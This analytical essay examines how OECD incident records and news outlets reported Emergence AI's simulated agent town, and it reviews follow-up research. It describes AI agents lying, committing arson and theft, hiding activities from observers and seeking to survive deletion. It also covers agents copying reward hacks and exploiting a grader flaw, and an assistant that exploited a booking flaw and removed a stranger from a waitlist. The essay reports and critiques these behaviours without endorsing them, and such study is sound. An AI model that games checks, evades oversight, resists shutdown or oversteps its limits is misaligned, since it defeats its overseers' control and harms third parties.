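### Two records of one experiment

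The first record, the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), is dated 14 May, the same day as Emergence AI's post. It classifies the arson, assaults, thefts and self-deletion as "harm to virtual communities and property" and then calls them "real realized harm". The other reason it gives is that such agents could plausibly hurt people in future, especially in military use. This point probably comes from an article containing the chief executive's "go rogue" warning, which Improve the News also summarised.

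The second, the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), dates from 1 June and has more mistakes. According to its summary, Claude and Gemini "maintained order", although Gemini's world had 683 recorded crimes, more than any other. It lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", but the only deaths were those of ten programs. It lists the industry as "Real estate", perhaps because buildings burned, though by Kitova's count Grok's agents set only six fires.

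Language models wrote both records. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards clusters that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the cluster gets the most common label. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, fills in the title, summary, industry and type of harm from three articles by different outlets. The OECD mentions no human review of the result. All three models are older than the ones that ran the town.

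A vote among articles mostly measures how the press wrote about an event. Articles about arson and extinction give the models little basis for concluding that nothing was harmed. The three articles behind the June record may also have said little about Gemini, since most headlines that week were about Grok.

The procedure also helps explain why there are two records. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Fortune and The Independent covered the study two weeks after the first articles. The monitor also compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones and merges duplicates, but it did not merge these two. One summary was about arson and self-deletion and the other about Grok's failure as a government, so they may have been too different to match.

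Both records carry a disclaimer that the information "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD". The OECD also says it does not independently verify the monitor's contents. That is fair warning to anyone who opens a record, but not to someone who sees only a total number of incidents.

### Does a simulation count as an incident?

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

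- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is a hazard.

The simulation was not an incident under the OECD's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the burned buildings reopened after four hours. They belonged to Emergence AI, which had built the arson tool. People can lose digital property, as PocketOS did in April when a coding assistant deleted a database the company needed, but nobody outside the experiment lost anything in the town. The May record classifies the simulation as an incident by adding the word "virtual" before "communities and property", a word the OECD's definition does not include.

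The second argument in the June record is that Grok's earlier hate speech and sexualised images harmed real people. That harm was real, but it came from separate events, and counting it here would make any later story about Grok an incident.

"Hazard" would have been easier to defend. The May record's point about future deployments supports that label only weakly, because a different deployment would be a different event with different instructions. A better argument, which is in neither record, is that the agents had internet access and might have done something on a real website. But Akkil and colleagues say that this access had "sandboxed limits", and nothing suggests that an agent got past them. The best label was probably "complementary information", because the study was research about a risk. That label is mentioned and rejected in both records.

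A third record is an example of what the label is meant for. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes thousands of OpenAI agents that escaped containment, posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A language model wrote this record too, so the details need checking, but the site and the company exist, and other people had to deal with the consequences. A simple count of incidents gives the simulated town twice the weight of this event.

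### Live Science, Shaastra and Sciencing

Drew Turney's article for Live Science, published on 18 September, has the right question in its headline, whether agents would do the same in the real world. But the summary beneath it gives the makers' view that their platform is the best way to find out. The opening repeats their explanation that the agents turned to crime because they had "ample time to evolve distinct personality traits", although Grok's agents were punching each other within hours. Turney also describes the town's 40 locations as "over 40 distinct virtual environments", which makes one small town sound like a large set of tests.

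The IIT Madras magazine Shaastra interviewed three people at Emergence AI for its June issue. Its article opens by calling the result "chaos" in all five worlds, then makes an exception for one. It also says Claude's agents "stayed honest" among themselves. The company's June paper contradicts this, reporting 18 confirmed lies in their world.

The interviews are more useful for showing what the company worries about. Ravi Kokku, a co-founder, asks how a business would know in six months whether its agents were drifting from their goals. Prasenjit Dey, who heads the company in India, describes a firm whose agents come from several suppliers, some of which test less carefully than others. He asks how the firm could stop an agent that notices a weakness from colluding with another. The question is sensible, but it can't be answered from the town experiment, because the worst pair in the mixed-model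 world, Flora and Mira, ran on the same model.

Shaastra also describes a comparable project, AI Village, run by the British non-profit AI Digest. It had been running for 435 days, with 15 agents working on real computers. The agents mostly cooperate, but researchers have seen frustration and deception. When an agent running on GPT struggled with a video game the group had built, one running on DeepSeek appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds. AI Digest co-founder Adam Binksmith compares the project to an ecosystem that an anthropologist might study, and it is not a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that friction between agents takes whatever form their surroundings allow, which was nagging in AI Village, where the agents had no tool for punching one another.

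The latest and least cautious of the three articles is *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), which summarised the June paper for the website Sciencing on 21 November. Yetman gets the crime totals right and reports that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed-model world, but not that they committed only three. He lists what the agents were forbidden to do without mentioning that the company had supplied tools for doing it.

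Yetman then suggests that commercial models might also violate other limits, such as rules on pornographic material or on helping users break the law. The study offers almost no support for this, because punching a rival in a survival game with a tool the model was given does not show how it would answer a user who asks for something illegal. Developers train models specifically to refuse such requests, and other researchers test those refusals directly.

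### Old objections and new ones

Critics doubted the results for four main reasons: the company showed only one run per world, it did not explain what caused the behaviour, it gave the agents tools for the forbidden acts, and the agents had to compete to survive. Reporters could have mentioned all four from the start, because they were visible in Akkil and colleagues' post of 14 May. Modernity and Felton did report the tools, and Euronews (2026) reported in May that agents had to earn energy in a "resource-constrained environment". The unnamed experts in Satarov's September article raised the first two points again.

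The June paper adds reasons for doubt that nobody could have known in May. One concerns the repeated runs. The company responds to doubts about chance by saying that each world kept the same general character from run to run. But Akkil and colleagues judged this character themselves, using a list of labels that they call "intentionally coarse", and they did not apply the labels strictly. By their definition, a world has collapsed if fewer than half of its starting agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. The GPT-5-mini world ended with no agents and the mixed-model world with three, so both meet this definition. They instead labeled the first "dysfunction", which by definition requires an intact population, and the second "complexity".

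The worlds may still have differed, but "the same character every time" is a weak assurance when the labels are this loose. A table of deaths and crimes for every run would be much better evidence, and the company must have those numbers. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues promise logs only for the representative runs, so outsiders could not check the others even after a full release. In late August, the paper's Hugging Face page had no linked dataset, though the company may have put its files elsewhere.

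The paper is also inconsistent about causes. In its section on limitations, Akkil and colleagues repeat that they make no causal claims about the models. But they make one when they define their crime count, writing that a high count under identical rules means the tendency to use force is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions".

Emergence AI says the tools create moral dilemmas, but the police that Hyland-Wood and colleagues described were powerless, so the agents faced those dilemmas with very little law to restrain them. The company has given no real answer on survival pressure. The obvious test is to run the same town without the threat of death and see whether the crimes stop. The platform could do this, but Emergence AI has not published such a run, and no outside team is known to have repeated the experiment.

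### Emergence World 2

The company instead released the results of a second experiment, Emergence World 2, on 15 September, three days before Turney's article about the first. 杨 covered it for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* ("AI simulation shows out-of-control behaviour"). Seven identical worlds ran for 16 days on different models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers also staged emergencies, such as phishing attacks and disinformation campaigns. The June paper had already described these "shock events" as a feature of the platform.

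According to 杨, the agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers found hard to understand, and tried to hide their activities. In one scenario, they accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

The last of these would be the most serious, because it concerns human control over the agents. But the report gives no figures and does not say which models were involved. A shorter item on the same site, 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, which credits Bloomberg, also omits these details. Neither mentions a comparison world without staged emergencies, so readers can't tell what the emergencies changed. The vote to "kill" an agent sounds less strange given that the first town already had a procedure for voting residents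 out.

The context had changed since May. Modernity had linked the first experiment to drones and weapons. 杨 linked the second to the real attack on Hugging Face and to AI executives' calls for slower development.

### Do agents pick up rule-breaking from each other?

Most headlines in May and June left out the finding that Emergence AI put first, that agents adopt the bad habits of those around them. The company's evidence about Claude was three acts by one agent. In November, Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School reported a far larger test of the general idea in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design of each in advance.

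The experiments were about cheating at programming. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass them all. An agent could honestly fail that test or stop and report it, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. The instructions forbade this. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually marked each submission as accepted or rejected.

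The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A team record that was still empty | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
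| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% is surprising because those agents had nobody to copy. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

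Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may show agents a method that works. Both probably contribute. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same cheat, which supports the first explanation. But many copied it even after it was rejected, which supports the second.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

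The cheating did not always persist. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes the company's simulation of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. After the group had correctly solved 37 of them, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

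#### What this means for the town

These studies make Emergence AI's general claim much more credible. The company said in May, on much thinner evidence, that a model which behaves well alone can behave badly after seeing what others do, and that safety tests of single agents will miss this.

They don't support what it said about Claude. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than the one in the town, and it never copied the cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Other Claude models have copied cheats. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models seems to depend heavily on the task, which is another reason to distrust "Claude was the safest" as a general statement.

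Vaid's agents also behaved differently from Kade. They copied a useful trick from a teammate who had done them no harm, whereas Kade was retaliating against Flora.

Akkil and colleagues also have trouble applying their own theory to the mixed-model world. They credit the sharp fall in the Grok agents' violations to a "low-violation majority" around them, but a page later they praise the two Claude agents for carrying on a research project despite a "high-violation majority" in the same town. The first description is right, because two of the town's ten agents committed nine tenths of the crimes. The Claude agents' project is still hard to reconcile with the May post's picture of safe agents learning bad habits from their neighbours. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions to be scored later, and it also built a brick monument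 to agents that had died.

### Agents outside simulations

By the autumn, agents had broken restrictions on real systems too. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported in August that an Australian man had asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than normally allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered a British government evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online.

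These cases make the general worry in the May articles look more reasonable than it did at the time, but they don't make the town better evidence for it. Unlike the town's agents, the Australian assistant had no rivals, no energy level to keep up and no list of crimes to choose from. It was trying to do what its user wanted, and it found the flaw by itself. The fitness class case is therefore more informative than the town's library fire about what an AI assistant might do to strangers. None of these cases involved a drone or a weapon, so they add no support for Modernity's most alarming claim.
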